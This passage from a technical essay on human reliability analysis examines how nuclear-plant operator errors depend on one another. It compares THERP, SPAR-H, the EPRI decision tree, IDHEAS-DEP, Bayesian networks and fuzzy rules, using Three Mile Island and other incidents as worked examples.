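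A small calculation shows how this differs from THERP, in which each action depends only on the one before. Suppose a crew misdiagnoses a certain kind of event once in 200 times. Four actions follow the diagnosis, and each fails 95% of the time if the diagnosis is wrong and 0.5% of the time if it is right. The failures are otherwise independent. Each action's overall HEP is just under 0.01.

| Action | Chance of failure, given that all earlier actions failed |
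|---|---|
| First | 0.0097 |
| Second | 0.47 |
| Third | 0.94 |
| Fourth | 0.95 |

The chance that all four fail is about one in 250. An analyst who had good data on pairs of actions would measure a degree of dependence of 0.46, close to THERP's high level. But if the analyst then applied the same conditional probability of 0.47 at each step, as THERP's rule implies, the chance of four failures would come out at about one in 1,000. The rule misses the fact that a second failure is further evidence of a wrong diagnosis. By the third action there is hardly any doubt left. (Treating the four as independent would give about one in 110 million.)

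The accident involved both static and dynamic causal dependence. The misleading light and the training about full pressurizers were static, because they existed before anything went wrong. Eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators had cut back injection because the pressurizer level was rising. That crew recognised the leak after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9% power, so there was no serious damage. Two crews who had never worked together made the same error, which points to something they shared before either incident began.

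By throttling the water, the crew strengthened the evidence for their wrong diagnosis. With less water going in, more of the remaining water turned to steam, and the pressurizer stayed full.

Whaley and Kelly list conditions that give an analyst good reason to expect dependence between whole human failure events. They include misleading feedback, masked symptoms, disbelieved indications, a heavy workload and a situation that triggers a well-practised response. Three Mile Island had all of these. An analyst applying their criteria would therefore expect dependence there, so the accident does not contradict their view that dependence between such events is the exception. To apply the criteria before 1979, however, the analyst would have had to know that the light did not measure the valve's position and that the crew had got used to a hot pipe.

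Another of their suggestions works less well here. They advise analysts to look for a success between two failures in the event tree, because it could indicate that the operators' mindset had changed. Eight minutes into the accident, an operator found and corrected a real fault, the closed valves on the backup water supply, but this did not correct the mistaken belief about the leak. The commission thought the episode had added to the confusion. A success is evidence of a changed mindset only if the operators had to recognize their mistake to achieve it.

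Interruptions are a similar case. Whaley and Kelly note that working memory holds only about four items, and that people keep them there by rehearsing them or encountering reminders. A new alarm, a shift change or a trip to the toilet could therefore make an operator lose a wrong idea. The operators at Three Mile Island were interrupted often, but each time they turned back to the panel they saw the same dark light and the same high level, which would have led someone seeing them for the first time to the same conclusion.

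### Slips recover more easily than mistakes

Whaley and Kelly expect mistakes, but not slips, to carry over from one event to the next. In a slip, someone means to do the right thing but does something else, whereas in a mistake the intention is wrong. The operators meant to throttle the injection, so their error was a mistake.

A slip can still make later work harder by adding to the workload. But the person who made it usually has an advantage in finding it, because the result doesn't match what they intended.

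Woods found a large difference of this kind in a simulator study published in 1984, which James Reason describes in *Human Error* (1990). In the study, 23 experienced nuclear crews took part in 99 simulated emergencies covering eight events. Woods divided their errors into failures to identify the state of the plant (misdiagnoses) and failures to carry out an action correctly (execution errors). The crews discovered half of their execution errors themselves, but none of their misdiagnoses. Only someone from outside the crew with "fresh eyes" discovered any misdiagnoses, and fixation was the most common reason that they went uncorrected.

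In the terms used for risk models, the crew's own non-recovery probability was about 0.5 for errors of execution and close to 1 for errors of diagnosis. Pooling the two would give an intermediate figure that was wrong for both. The count of zero recoveries from misdiagnosis needs some caution, though. Crews often form a first guess and drop it within a minute, and if observers count only the misdiagnoses that last, crews will look worse at correcting themselves than they are. *Behind Human Error* is less absolute, saying that it "usually takes a person with a fresh point of view" to end a fixation.

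Woods's result fits the usual account of how the leak at Three Mile Island ended. In that account, the next shift's supervisor came in early, looked at the readings and suggested closing the block valve. The commission was less sure. Edward Frederick, one of the two operators on duty from the start, testified both that the crew closed the valve at the supervisor's suggestion and that they closed it because they could think of nothing else to do.

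Other newcomers had made no such difference. George Kunder, who was in charge of technical support for the unit, arrived within the first hour but did not identify the leak, although he later told the commission that the combination of a full pressurizer and low pressure was unlike anything in past experience. It may matter how a newcomer learns about the problem, because a colleague who asks the crew what is going on receives their explanation along with the facts. Checking the instruments first gives the newcomer a chance to form a different explanation.

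The crew's diagnosis was still partly wrong after they closed the block valve. The leak stopped and the pressure began to rise, which was strong evidence that the valve had been open and that the reactor had lost a lot of water. But the crew took almost another hour to restore full injection. A risk model that scored "block valve closed" as recovery would have counted the error as corrected while the crew were still acting on much of the misdiagnosis.

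*Behind Human Error* suggests several ways to get an independent view without waiting for the next shift. A plant can bring in someone with a different background, have part of the team assess the situation separately, or appoint a devil's advocate to criticise the team's conclusions. It can also improve the displays, because poor feedback about whether an action is working contributes to many fixations. A better display would have helped everyone in the control room, including the newcomers.

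### Rank and the reluctance to object

A crew can also fail when one member has noticed the problem. On 28 December 1978, United Airlines flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear came down with an unusual thump and an indicator light failed to confirm that the gear had locked. The captain circled for about an hour while the crew investigated and prepared the cabin for an emergency landing. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing 10 of the 189 people on board.

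About 25 minutes before the crash, the flight engineer had warned that another 15 minutes in the air would leave them very low on fuel. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and respond to what the crew said about it. It also found that the other two crew members contributed by failing either to grasp how serious the situation was or to get their concern across.

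At Three Mile Island, by contrast, nobody seems to have known the correct diagnosis and kept quiet about it. In the cockpit, the crew had information about the fuel and even said it aloud, but it did not change the captain's plan. Research on cockpit recordings from other accidents has linked hints and tentative wording to captains not acting on suggestions. Junior crew members have a reason to speak that way, because the captain outranks them.

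To correct an error, then, a colleague has to notice it, say so clearly, and persuade the person in charge. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the colleague corrects 73% of errors. If the colleague still notices 90% of errors but speaks clearly about only half of them, and the person in charge acts on only half of those objections, the colleague corrects 23%. A test of how well the colleague spots errors would give the same result in both cases. United later became one of the first airlines to train crews to speak up and listen to each other, which is now called crew resource management.

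Trust can have the same effect as rank, but at an earlier stage, because it can keep a person from noticing the error they would need to speak up about. Swain and Guttmann argue that someone who considers a colleague reliable expects the colleague's work to be correct, and will often fail to "see" a plainly visible error in it.

### THERP's table for a control-room crew

The final edition of the THERP handbook includes assumptions about how many people will be available after an abnormal event and how much their errors depend on each other.

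| Time since the crew recognised the event | Person who becomes available | Assumed dependence |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | First reactor operator | |
| 1 minute | Second, more senior operator | High, with the first operator |
| 5 minutes | Shift supervisor | Low to moderate, with the other operators |
| 15 minutes | Shift technical adviser | Low to moderate for diagnosis and major events; high to complete for detailed operations |

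The NRC created the last of these posts after the accident, as part of a wider plan, described in its *Task I.A*, to make sure that every shift had enough qualified people. The adviser was to have a degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves in accidents. The adviser had no switches to operate, and so could stand back and think about what the readings meant. In 1985 the NRC also began to allow plants to give the job to one of the senior operators on the shift, if that person had the necessary education. This keeps the expertise in the control room, but makes the adviser less detached.

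If each person alone would misdiagnose one event in ten, and their errors were independent, all four would be wrong about one event in 10,000. With the table's levels of dependence, all four would be wrong about one event in 865 if we take low dependence for the supervisor and the adviser, or one in 348 if we take moderate dependence. With high dependence throughout, they would all be wrong about one event in 60.

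At Three Mile Island the second operator and the supervisor shared the first operator's view. Kunder, whose role was closest to a technical adviser's, shared it as far as the leak was concerned. Given that the first operator was wrong, the chance that all three would agree with him is 1 to 3% under the table's dependence levels and 17% under high dependence throughout. Taken at face value, the accident favours high dependence throughout over the table's levels by a factor of between 6 and 14.

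We are examining this accident because everyone in the crew misdiagnosed it, so we cannot use it to estimate the average level of dependence in a crew. On other occasions a supervisor or an engineer must have corrected an operator within minutes, and few people outside the plant would have heard about it. The cause of the error is a stronger reason to doubt the table. All four people relied on the same light and the same level gauge, and the plant's licensed staff had similar training, so the supervisor's seniority and the engineer's education gave them less independence than the table implies.

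Bell and Swain are more cautious. In their example of a coolant leak, they expect several extra people to be in the control room after an hour, but they give no credit for more than three licensed operators, because the shift supervisor is still in charge and the others are likely to follow the supervisor's thinking. Dependence is therefore stronger when the supervisor makes the first mistake. A supervisor can overrule an operator's diagnosis fairly easily, so low or moderate dependence may be reasonable if the operator is wrong first. Operators are much less likely to correct a supervisor's diagnosis, and the table has no separate entry for that case.

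The handbook also has a curve for the chance that the control-room staff as a whole will fail to diagnose an event in the time available. It falls from one in ten after 10 minutes to one in 1,000 after half an hour and one in 10,000 after an hour. Swain and Guttmann based the curve on judgement and allowed wide uncertainty around it. The curve treats time mainly as a benefit, which is reasonable if the crew are still looking for an explanation. But a crew that has already settled on a wrong one can spend the extra time acting on it, as the crew at Three Mile Island did.

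### Crews in later simulators

After the accident, American plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first deciding what had caused them. A wrong diagnosis therefore has less effect on the actions that follow. The change also raises the question of whether the crew's understanding still matters.

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis investigated this in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (1994). They gave crews from two plants variants of two difficult emergencies, a coolant leak into a connected system and a loss of the means to remove heat, and analysed 38 runs. In several runs, the crew's own assessment of the situation let them handle problems that the procedures did not fully cover. A crew that only followed the steps would have been less able to do so. A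 shared understanding can therefore lead to recovery as well as dependence.

A later international study gave crews a problem similar to the one at Three Mile Island. At the Halden simulator in Norway, 14 licensed crews dealt with an easier and a harder version of a leak inside a steam generator. In the easier version, only one crew failed to identify and isolate the damaged generator within the time limit. In the harder version, another fault hid the radiation readings that normally reveal such a leak, and seven crews missed the time limit.

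Near the end of the harder version, the crews used a relief valve on the pressurizer to lower the pressure, and it did not close fully afterwards. For seven crews, the panel wrongly showed that the valve was closed, and none of them ordered the block valve shut within the five minutes allowed. For the other seven, the panel correctly showed that the relief valve was still open, and all of them ordered the block valve shut in time. If the indication had made no difference, a split this extreme would occur by chance about once in 1,700 studies.

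These crews had three decades of lessons from 1979 to draw on, and each had several people watching the panel. The false indication still misled all seven crews, as static causal dependence would predict. Five minutes is a short time, however, and we can't tell from this result how many crews would have kept trusting the indicator for two hours.

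## Rules for assigning dependence, applied to a stuck-open spray valve

An analyst who assigns dependence in advance cannot know what a crew will believe, so most methods start from facts the analyst can look up, such as whether the same crew takes both actions and how much time passes between them. For the same pair of actions, three such methods give estimates of the chance of a second failure that range from 0.35% to 100%.

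### The incident and the two human failures

On 4 September 2020, operators at the Donald C. Cook plant in Michigan lowered the power of one reactor slightly to test some turbine valves. One of the reactor's spray valves opened fully and would not close, because debris from the compressed-air supply had jammed its controls. Spray valves reduce the reactor's pressure when it gets too high, by letting cooler water into the steam at the top of the pressurizer. The operators shut down the reactor, but the pressure kept falling and emergency injection started automatically. They stopped three of the main coolant pumps, which cut off the spray, and turned off the injection. The pressure returned to normal.

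Kichline and colleagues use this incident as a worked example in IDHEAS-DEP, the NRC's 2021 guidance on dependence, and consider what might have happened with a different crew. In the most likely path to core damage, the crew first fails to stop the injection, which is the opposite of the error at Three Mile Island. The pressurizer fills with water in about 20 minutes, and the water escapes through two relief valves, which the analysis assumes stick open. Meanwhile, the tank that supplies the injection pumps runs down.

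When the tank is 30% full, 338 minutes after the shutdown, the crew has to prepare for a second task, switching the pumps to recirculation so that they draw on the water that has collected at the bottom of the reactor building. If the crew doesn't make the switch, the pumps fail when the tank is nearly empty.

| Action | Time needed | Time available | HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the injection | 15 minutes | 338 minutes | 0.00021 |
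| Start recirculation | 12 minutes | 75 minutes | 0.0035 |

The largest part of the second human error probability, 0.0015, is the chance that the crew misunderstands the situation or the procedure. Another 0.0011 is the chance that it hesitates because recirculation would bring radiation into a neighbouring building. These are estimates for a demonstration, based on stated assumptions rather than interviews or simulator runs. If the two failures were independent, both would happen in about one in 1.4 million such events.

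### SPAR-H: crew, time, location and cues

In SPAR-H, the analyst describes a pair of actions by four features and reads off one of THERP's levels of dependence.

| Crew | Time | Location | Level with no new cues | Level with new cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Close | Same | Complete | Complete |
| Same | Close | Different | High | High |
| Same | Not close | Same | High | Moderate |
| Same | Not close | Different | Moderate | Low |
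| Different | Close | Same or different | Moderate | Moderate |
| Different | Not close | Same or different | Low | Low |

This example applies the table to the spray valve, which the NRC did not do. It assumes that one crew takes both actions in the main control room. The actions are hours apart, and the falling tank level is a new cue, so the dependence is moderate. THERP's equation for moderate dependence raises the chance of failing to start recirculation from 0.0035 to 0.146.

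This result depends on debatable choices. The time allowed for the first action ends exactly when the second task begins, so an analyst might call the two close in time. Dependence would then be complete and the second failure certain. If the analyst decided that the tank level was not a new cue, because it had been on display all along, dependence would be high and the probability of the second failure would be 0.50. Treating two panels in the control room as different locations would reduce dependence to low and the probability to 0.053.

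New cues affect the assigned dependence only when the same crew acts at two well-separated times. This is surprising because Whaley and Kelly argue that good information, whatever its source, is more likely than anything else to break dependence.

None of the combinations in the table gives zero dependence, but the SPAR-H manual allows an analyst to assign zero by deciding, before using the table, that the pair needs no dependence calculation. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) advises analysts to make that decision first and to look for a compelling reason to think the second action depends on the first. It also says analysts need not follow the table if they can justify another level. For the spray valve, an analyst following this advice could reasonably choose zero, because the two actions have different purposes and cues. The conditional probability would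 then stay at 0.0035.

SPAR-H also requires at least moderate dependence for the third error in a series and at least high dependence for the fourth. The rule comes from THERP, where it applies to successive people checking one piece of work. Whaley and Kelly found that analysts were applying it to any human failure event that was third or fourth in a cutset. Whaley and Kelly would limit it to recoveries by the kind of trusting, over-the-shoulder checker described earlier.

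Another of the NRC's worked examples indicates how much this misuse can matter. A crew fails to shut down a reactor by hand, then fails to drive in the control rods, and finally has to inject boron, which absorbs neutrons. The HEP for the boron injection is 0.0085 before any adjustment for dependence. An analyst who saw no dependence but applied the rule because this action comes third would raise it to 0.15. Using the table alone would raise it to 1, because the same crew takes all the actions in the same room within a short time. The NRC's detailed analysis puts it at 0.0099.

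### The EPRI decision tree

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, worked with the NRC on a method for analysing human error during fires. EPRI and NRC's *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* appeared in final form in 2012. To assign dependence by this method, the analyst follows a decision tree with these branches, in order:

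1. whether the crew succeeded at another action between the two failures
2. whether the same crew takes both actions
3. whether the actions involve the same thinking, such as a shared diagnosis
4. whether the cues arrive together or one after the other
5. whether the actions take place in the same location
6. how much time separates them
7. whether stress is at least moderate.

Unlike SPAR-H's table, the tree has a branch for a shared diagnosis, the connection that mattered at Three Mile Island. It also divides time into several bands, while SPAR-H has only "close" and "not close".

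Kichline and colleagues applied the tree, citing its 2009 draft, to both of their examples. In each example, no success came between the actions, and the same crew performed them in the same location. The actions involved different thinking, and their cues arrived one after the other. The last two branches then determined the level of dependence.

| Time between actions | Stress | Level of dependence |
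|---|---|---|
| 30 to 60 minutes | Low | Low |
| 30 to 60 minutes | Moderate or high | Moderate |
| 60 to 120 minutes | Moderate or high | Low |

For the spray valve, the analysts chose the bottom row, low dependence, and calculated that this adds about 0.05 to the second human error probability (HEP). The exact conditional probability is 0.053. Their choice of 60 to 120 minutes is hard to reconcile with their own timings, in which the second cue comes 338 minutes after the first.

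A small change in the inputs can change the result a lot. If the crew had 50 minutes between actions instead of 70, dependence would rise from low to moderate and the conditional probability of failure from 0.053 to 0.146. Losing 20 minutes would not make a crew nearly three times as likely to fail, but jumps of about this size are unavoidable in a method with only five levels.

### IDHEAS-DEP: finding out what the first failure changes

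IDHEAS-DEP also begins with shared features, but the analyst uses them only to identify what to investigate. The analyst then has to explain how the first failure would make the second action harder.

The analyst first tests for complete dependence, as described earlier, by checking whether a shared procedure has a defect that the crew cannot recover from in time. Recovery may be possible if there is enough time, the procedure includes recovery steps, and someone outside the crew, such as the shift technical adviser, is available to notice that recovery is needed. The two spray-valve actions share an opening procedure, but a defect in it is unlikely to have caused the first failure, so dependence is not complete.

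Next, the analyst considers five relationships between the actions: same function or system, closeness in time, same people, same location and same procedure. If none applies, the actions are independent. Independence will be rare for control-room actions, which nearly always share at least a location.

Each relationship can have one or more effects on the second action. Sharing a crew, for example, might lead to a shared mistaken belief, fatigue or a shortage of staff. The analyst can rule out an effect by explaining why it would not occur, and must rate each remaining effect low, medium or high. Each rating has a number, from 0.002 for some mild effects to 0.35 for a procedure that the crew now interprets using a mistaken understanding of the situation. The number for lack of time depends on the ratio of time available to time needed. It is negligible when the ratio is above 4, 0.1 when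 the ratio is between 1 and 2, and 1 when there is not enough time.

This is how the NRC judged the spray-valve pair:

| Relationship | Judgement | Added impact |
|---|---|---|
| Function or system | Same cooling system, but different aims and cues, and a reliable tank-level reading | 0 |
| Time | Not close | 0 |
| People | Training and different procedures rule out a shared mistaken belief, but the crew is tired after five hours | 0.002 |
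| Location | Same control room, with no effect on working conditions | 0 |
| Procedure | Shared opening procedure, clear and well practised | 0 |

The analyst combines the impacts d₁, d₂ and so on with the second action's individual HEP, k:

conditional error probability = 1 − (1 − k)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

The second action succeeds only if none of its ordinary or added causes of failure occurs. For the spray valve, the probability that the second action fails is therefore 1 − 0.9965 × 0.998, or about 0.0055.

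If a is the combined impact, 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…, the formula gives a + (1 − a)k, which is THERP's equation. But the analyst calculates the degree of dependence from specific effects instead of choosing among five values. Here a is 0.002, which falls between THERP's two lowest values, zero and 0.05.

This quick version is called the screening analysis. In the detailed analysis, the analyst recalculates the individual HEP with the model that produced it, changing the conditions that the first failure would have altered. For the spray valve this gives 0.0035, the same as the individual HEP, because the individual HEP already included fatigue. Without fatigue, the individual HEP would have been 0.0026. The NRC acknowledges that its screening result counts fatigue twice, which it allowed to compare the two versions.

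### Why the answers differ so much

| Method and judgement | Second fails, given that the first has failed | Both fail | Who calculated the conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H table, close in time | 1 | 1 in 4,800 | Own calculation |
| SPAR-H table, not close, no new cues | 0.50 | 1 in 9,500 | Own calculation |
| SPAR-H table, not close, new cues | 0.146 | 1 in 33,000 | Own calculation |
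| EPRI tree, low dependence | 0.053 | 1 in 89,000 | Level from the NRC, exact value own calculation |
| IDHEAS-DEP, screening | 0.0055 | 1 in 870,000 | NRC |
| IDHEAS-DEP, detailed | 0.0035 | 1 in 1.4 million | NRC |
| SPAR-H guidance, no compelling reason for dependence | 0.0035 | 1 in 1.4 million | Own calculation |

The table uses the NRC's individual HEPs throughout to isolate the effect of the dependence rules. The lowest joint HEPs are small enough that many analysts would replace them with a floor, a minimum joint HEP.

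Kichline and colleagues expected their method to give lower numbers than the fire method, and say that the extra detail helps remove excess caution. But the low result here comes almost entirely from the discounts. An analyst must keep an effect unless they have the information to discount it, and must rate it high if they cannot judge its size. If we keep all nine effects under the four relationships other than time and rate them high, the conditional probability is 0.78. The method can therefore give values from 0.0055 to 0.78 for this pair, depending on how much the analyst knows or is willing to assume.

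The tenfold gap between the NRC method and the EPRI tree amounts to a disagreement about whether this crew might be seriously confused. The NRC ruled out a shared mistaken belief because crews train regularly for coolant leaks and because symptom-based procedures make it hard to hold on to a wrong diagnosis. If it had rated the effect of such a belief as low instead, the screening result would have been 0.055, almost the same as the EPRI tree's. A high rating would have given 0.30.

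There is good reason to suspect that the two failures are linked. The first HEP is so low partly because the crew has more than five hours to notice that injection is still running. If they still fail, something unusual must have happened. Kichline and colleagues call such a failure "inconceivable", and an instructor at the NRC's training centre could think of only one cause, that the crew was disabled. A disabled crew would not start recirculation either. If one in 100 of the first failures had a cause that also guaranteed the second, the conditional probability would be 0.0135, about four times the NRC's detailed figure. If one in ten did, it would be 0.10.

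The first failure can also happen simply because the crew is a few minutes slow. If the relief valves stick open early and the crew cannot isolate the leak, the reactor needs the injection and the crew should leave it on, but the model still counts a failure to stop the injection in time. On the NRC's assumptions, the crew would be too slow 9.7% of the time if the leak became unstoppable after 20 minutes, and 0.06% of the time if it took 28 minutes. A slow crew has no mistaken belief to carry forward, so the NRC's low figure suits this case well.

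A single human failure event thus covers two situations, one with nearly complete dependence and one with almost none. Kichline and colleagues recognise that different scenarios within one accident sequence pose a technical challenge. An analyst could split the event in two and estimate how often each situation occurs, rather than choose a compromise level of dependence.

The numbers attached to the ratings also have limits. The guidance cites Three Mile Island as an example of a crew sharing a wrong belief, yet the highest rating for that effect is 0.3. A crew that firmly believed the reactor had too much water would fail to add more nearly every time. The figure makes sense as an average over crews that may or may not be firmly mistaken, but it is too low when the analyst knows the crew is firmly mistaken.

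### A success between two failures

IDHEAS-DEP treats dependence as broken if the crew succeeds at a relevant action between the two failures, because a crew that badly misunderstood the state of the plant would probably have failed at that action too. An action is usually relevant if it shares a system, crew, location, procedure or period of time with the failed actions. A cutset lists only failures, so analysts have to look for such a success in the event tree.

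The crew from the earlier calculation, which misdiagnoses one event in 200, provides a test of this rule. After one failure, the crew has a 0.47 chance of failing the next action. If it then succeeds at an action that also depends on the diagnosis, its chance of failing the one after that falls to 0.048, which is still five times the ordinary HEP of just under 0.01. Such a success removes most of the dependence and leaves roughly THERP's low level.

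A success that doesn't depend on the diagnosis is not evidence for or against it. Kichline and colleagues give the example of workers restoring power elsewhere in the plant, which may have no bearing on what the control room crew believes. Even a success by the same crew in the same room does not necessarily break the dependence. At Three Mile Island, the crew kept their mistaken belief after discovering the closed backup valves, although by the rule of thumb that discovery would have broken the dependence between cutting the injection and leaving the leak open.

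After a success, the second action's HEP can return to its individual value, but current practice doesn't let it go lower. In the same calculation, success at the first action would reduce the chance of failing the second from 0.0097 to 0.0052. Ignoring that reduction overstates the risk by a factor of less than two, whereas ignoring a first failure understates it by a factor of almost 50. An individual HEP also often assumes that earlier actions went to plan, in which case lowering it for a success would count that success twice.

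### Which default to start from

THERP's presumption of dependence and the SPAR-H guidance's presumption of independence apply to actions of different sizes, so both could be right. Whaley and Kelly think dependence between whole events is more of a concern when a reactor is shut down, because some instruments may be out of service and the procedures may be less complete.

The dispute matters most when the analyst doesn't know why the first action failed. The analyst will then raise the HEP only if they presume dependence rather than independence. IDHEAS-DEP is closer to presuming dependence, because it keeps effects in the calculation until the analyst has a reason to remove them.

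Wrongly assuming dependence exaggerates the risk. For the spray valve, assuming moderate dependence would make the estimated probability of joint failure 42 times as high as assuming independence. The NRC uses such estimates to judge how serious an inspection finding is, so a plant could face an overly harsh assessment or spend money on this sequence instead of a more dangerous one. Whaley and Kelly wrote their guidance partly to stop analysts from overusing dependence adjustments.

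Wrongly assuming that failures are independent makes a dangerous sequence look safe and can remove it from the analysis. A plant model contains so many cutsets that the software discards those below a chosen frequency. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100 years and leads to core damage if three operator actions fail, each with an HEP of 0.001. If the failures are independent, the frequency is once in 100 billion years, and a model with a cutoff of once in 10 billion years would drop the cutset. If instead the second and third actions each fail half the time when the actions before them have failed, the frequency is once in 400,000 years.

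An analyst who adds dependence only to the cutsets that remain will never correct one that has already been dropped. Grobbelaar, Hirt and colleagues, in *Human Reliability Dependency Analysis and Model Integration Process*, therefore set the human error probabilities to high values before the software searches for cutsets, and assess dependence afterwards. They describe this as a formidable challenge for a model with more than 100 operator actions after the initial fault.

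Someone is also more likely to catch an exaggerated sequence than a missing one, because an exaggerated sequence appears near the top of the results, where the plant's owner has good reason to question it. This favours presuming dependence at the start of an analysis, even if Whaley and Kelly are right that most pairs of whole events turn out to be independent.

Kichline and colleagues suggest a test that lets analysts avoid much of the argument over dependence. Analysts set the second HEP to 1 and check whether the plant's overall result changes. If it doesn't, they don't need to estimate the degree of dependence between those two actions, because it makes no practical difference.

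## Bayesian networks and fuzzy rules in place of fixed levels

If setting the second HEP to 1 changes the plant's overall result, the analyst needs to estimate dependence. THERP's five levels allow only a coarse estimate, and the level alone doesn't show why the two errors would tend to occur together. Proposed replacements include Bayesian networks, which start from the causes that two actions share, and fuzzy rules, which start from how similar the actions are.

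### A failure as evidence and a failure as a cause

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows. Each quantity has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. When the analyst enters a known fact, such as a failed action, the network updates the other probabilities. The earlier calculation for a crew that misdiagnoses one event in 200 was a small Bayesian network, with arrows from the diagnosis to four actions.

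Cheng and colleagues use Bayesian networks to model two kinds of dependence, static causal and dynamic causal. For their third kind, in which actions merely occur in sequence, an event tree is enough.

For static dependence, let Z be a condition that actions A and B share, such as the quality of a procedure, and let z be one of its possible states. The failure of A is evidence about Z:

P(z | A fails) = P(A fails | z) × P(z) / P(A fails)

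The chance that B fails is an average over the states of Z, weighted by these updated probabilities:

P(B fails | A fails) = Σ P(B fails | z) × P(z | A fails)

For dynamic dependence, let Z′ be a condition at the time of the second action, such as time pressure:

P(B fails | A fails) = Σ P(B fails | z′) × P(z′ | A fails)

The sum has the same form, but its last term now comes from a table of how A's failure changes the crew's situation. In the static case, a failure of A raises the estimated probability that B fails and a success lowers it, so B's overall failure rate stays the same. In the dynamic case, A's failures cause extra failures of B, so preventing A's failures would also prevent some of B's.

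### A procedure that is bad 5% of the time

Suppose two actions use the same procedure, which is bad 5% of the time. Each action fails 20% of the time with a bad procedure and 0.5% of the time with a good one, and the failures are otherwise independent. The HEP of each action is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.005, or 0.01475.

If the first action fails, the probability that the procedure is bad rises from 0.05 to 0.01/0.01475, or 0.678. The chance that the second action fails becomes:

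0.678 × 0.2 + 0.322 × 0.005 = 0.137

The degree of dependence is (0.137 − 0.01475)/(1 − 0.01475), or 0.124, a little below THERP's moderate level. The two actions fail together about once in 500 attempts, compared with once in 4,600 if they were independent. If the first action succeeds, the second action's HEP falls slightly, to 0.0129.

The result depends heavily on how much harm a bad procedure does.

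| Failure rate with a bad procedure | Chance that the procedure is bad, after one failure | Chance that the second action fails | Degree of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.137 | 0.124 |
| 50% | 84% | 0.421 | 0.403 |

For a dynamic example, suppose the procedure is good but failing the first action leaves the crew less time for the second. The chance of severe time pressure during the second action is 10% after a success and 60% after a failure. If the second action fails 5% of the time under severe time pressure and 0.5% of the time otherwise, its HEP is 0.0095 after a success and 0.032 after a failure, which gives a degree of dependence of about 0.02.

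### Opening relief valves by hand

Cheng and colleagues apply their method to a station blackout, in which a nuclear plant loses all its AC power. About ten minutes later, three operators go to open the main steam relief valves by hand. Opening them cools the reactor's coolant system and lowers its pressure. The job takes about 128 turns of a valve, and the operators carry earplugs in case a safety valve opens nearby.

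In the first human failure event, the operators fail to follow the appropriate procedure because they misread it, misinterpret it or miscommunicate. In the second, they fail to open the valves because they act on the wrong component. The analysis uses Phoenix, a method that traces each human failure event to specific failure modes and then to factors such as stress. The two events share two factors, stress and team effectiveness, each either nominal or degraded. The probability of the degraded state, estimated from questionnaire scores, is 0.333 for stress and 0.438 for team effectiveness.

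The published calculation follows only the miscommunication route, using these probabilities:

| Team effectiveness | Stress | Chance of miscommunication |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Nominal | 0.0002 |
| Nominal | Degraded | 0.0269 |
| Degraded | Nominal | 0.0088 |
| Degraded | Degraded | 0.0353 |

The evidence entered into the network is that the operators communicated *successfully*. This lowers the chance of degraded team effectiveness from 0.438 to 0.430 and of degraded stress from 0.333 to 0.323. The HEP for acting on the wrong component falls by about 2%, from 0.0004566 without dependence to 0.0004468 with it.

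The calculation overstates even this small effect. It divides by 1, but Bayes' rule requires dividing by the probability of successful communication, which is 0.987. The updated factors should be 0.436 and 0.327, and the second HEP should fall by roughly 1%.

The case study therefore tests only static dependence, and only after a success. In its event tree, the operators reach the valve-opening step only if they have followed the procedure, so the two failures cannot occur on the same path. The example does not show how much a failure would raise a later HEP.

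From the same table, we can calculate that after a miscommunication the chance of degraded stress would rise to 0.79 and the chance of degraded team effectiveness to 0.60. Miscommunication is 2.75 times as likely when both factors are degraded as it is on average. The second HEP therefore cannot rise by more than a factor of 2.75, to about 0.0013, however strongly stress and teamwork affect it. THERP's low dependence level would give 0.050, about 40 times as much.

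Dependence between such actions may still matter. In this model, stress and poor teamwork are common but still leave miscommunication unlikely, so one failure is weak evidence that another will follow. A mistaken belief about which valve is which could make both steps fail, but the example doesn't include one. A network can represent dependence only through the causes the analyst includes. A network containing only stress and teamwork would have missed the misleading panel light at Three Mile Island.

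### Fuzzy rules for similar actions

Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true. For example, two tasks 15 minutes apart can count as close in time to some degree, instead of falling on one side of a cutoff. In *Sensitivity analysis of a fuzzy expert system for modelling dependencies*, Zio, Baraldi and colleagues (2007) use this idea to judge dependence from four inputs: closeness in time and the similarity of cues, goals and performers.

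Each input has a scale from 0 to 1, on which an expert has placed familiar situations as anchor points, such as "same team" on the scale for performers. The analyst compares the two tasks with the anchors and marks a point, or a range if unsure.

The system then applies if-then rules. The first rules combine cues and goals into a measure of how related the tasks are. Cues count for more than goals. Tasks with completely similar cues but dissimilar goals are highly related, while tasks with dissimilar cues but completely similar goals are only moderately related. Further rules combine this measure with time and performers to give one of THERP's five levels. Several rules can apply at once, each to the extent that its conditions hold.

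The worked example is a boiling-water reactor that has failed to shut down automatically. The operators have started injecting boron to stop the reaction, and their procedure requires them to lower the water level. The low level would trigger an automatic drop in pressure, which they must block. If they don't block it, other pumps can flood the reactor and dilute the boron, and the operators have about 15 minutes to limit the flow. The analyst needs the probability that they fail to limit the flow, given that they failed to block the pressure drop.

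Baraldi, Podofillini and colleagues, in *Comparing the Treatment of Uncertainty in Bayesian Networks and Fuzzy Expert Systems*, rate the two tasks as having the same crew, largely different cues, and the same function carried out by different systems. Four rules apply:

| Closeness in time | Similarity of cues | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither close nor wide apart | None | Zero |
| Neither close nor wide apart | Low | Low |
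| Close | None | Low |
| Close | Low | Moderate |

The result fits low dependence to a degree of 0.8, moderate dependence to 0.2 and zero dependence to 0.15. These numbers are degrees of fit, not probabilities, so they don't have to add up to 1.

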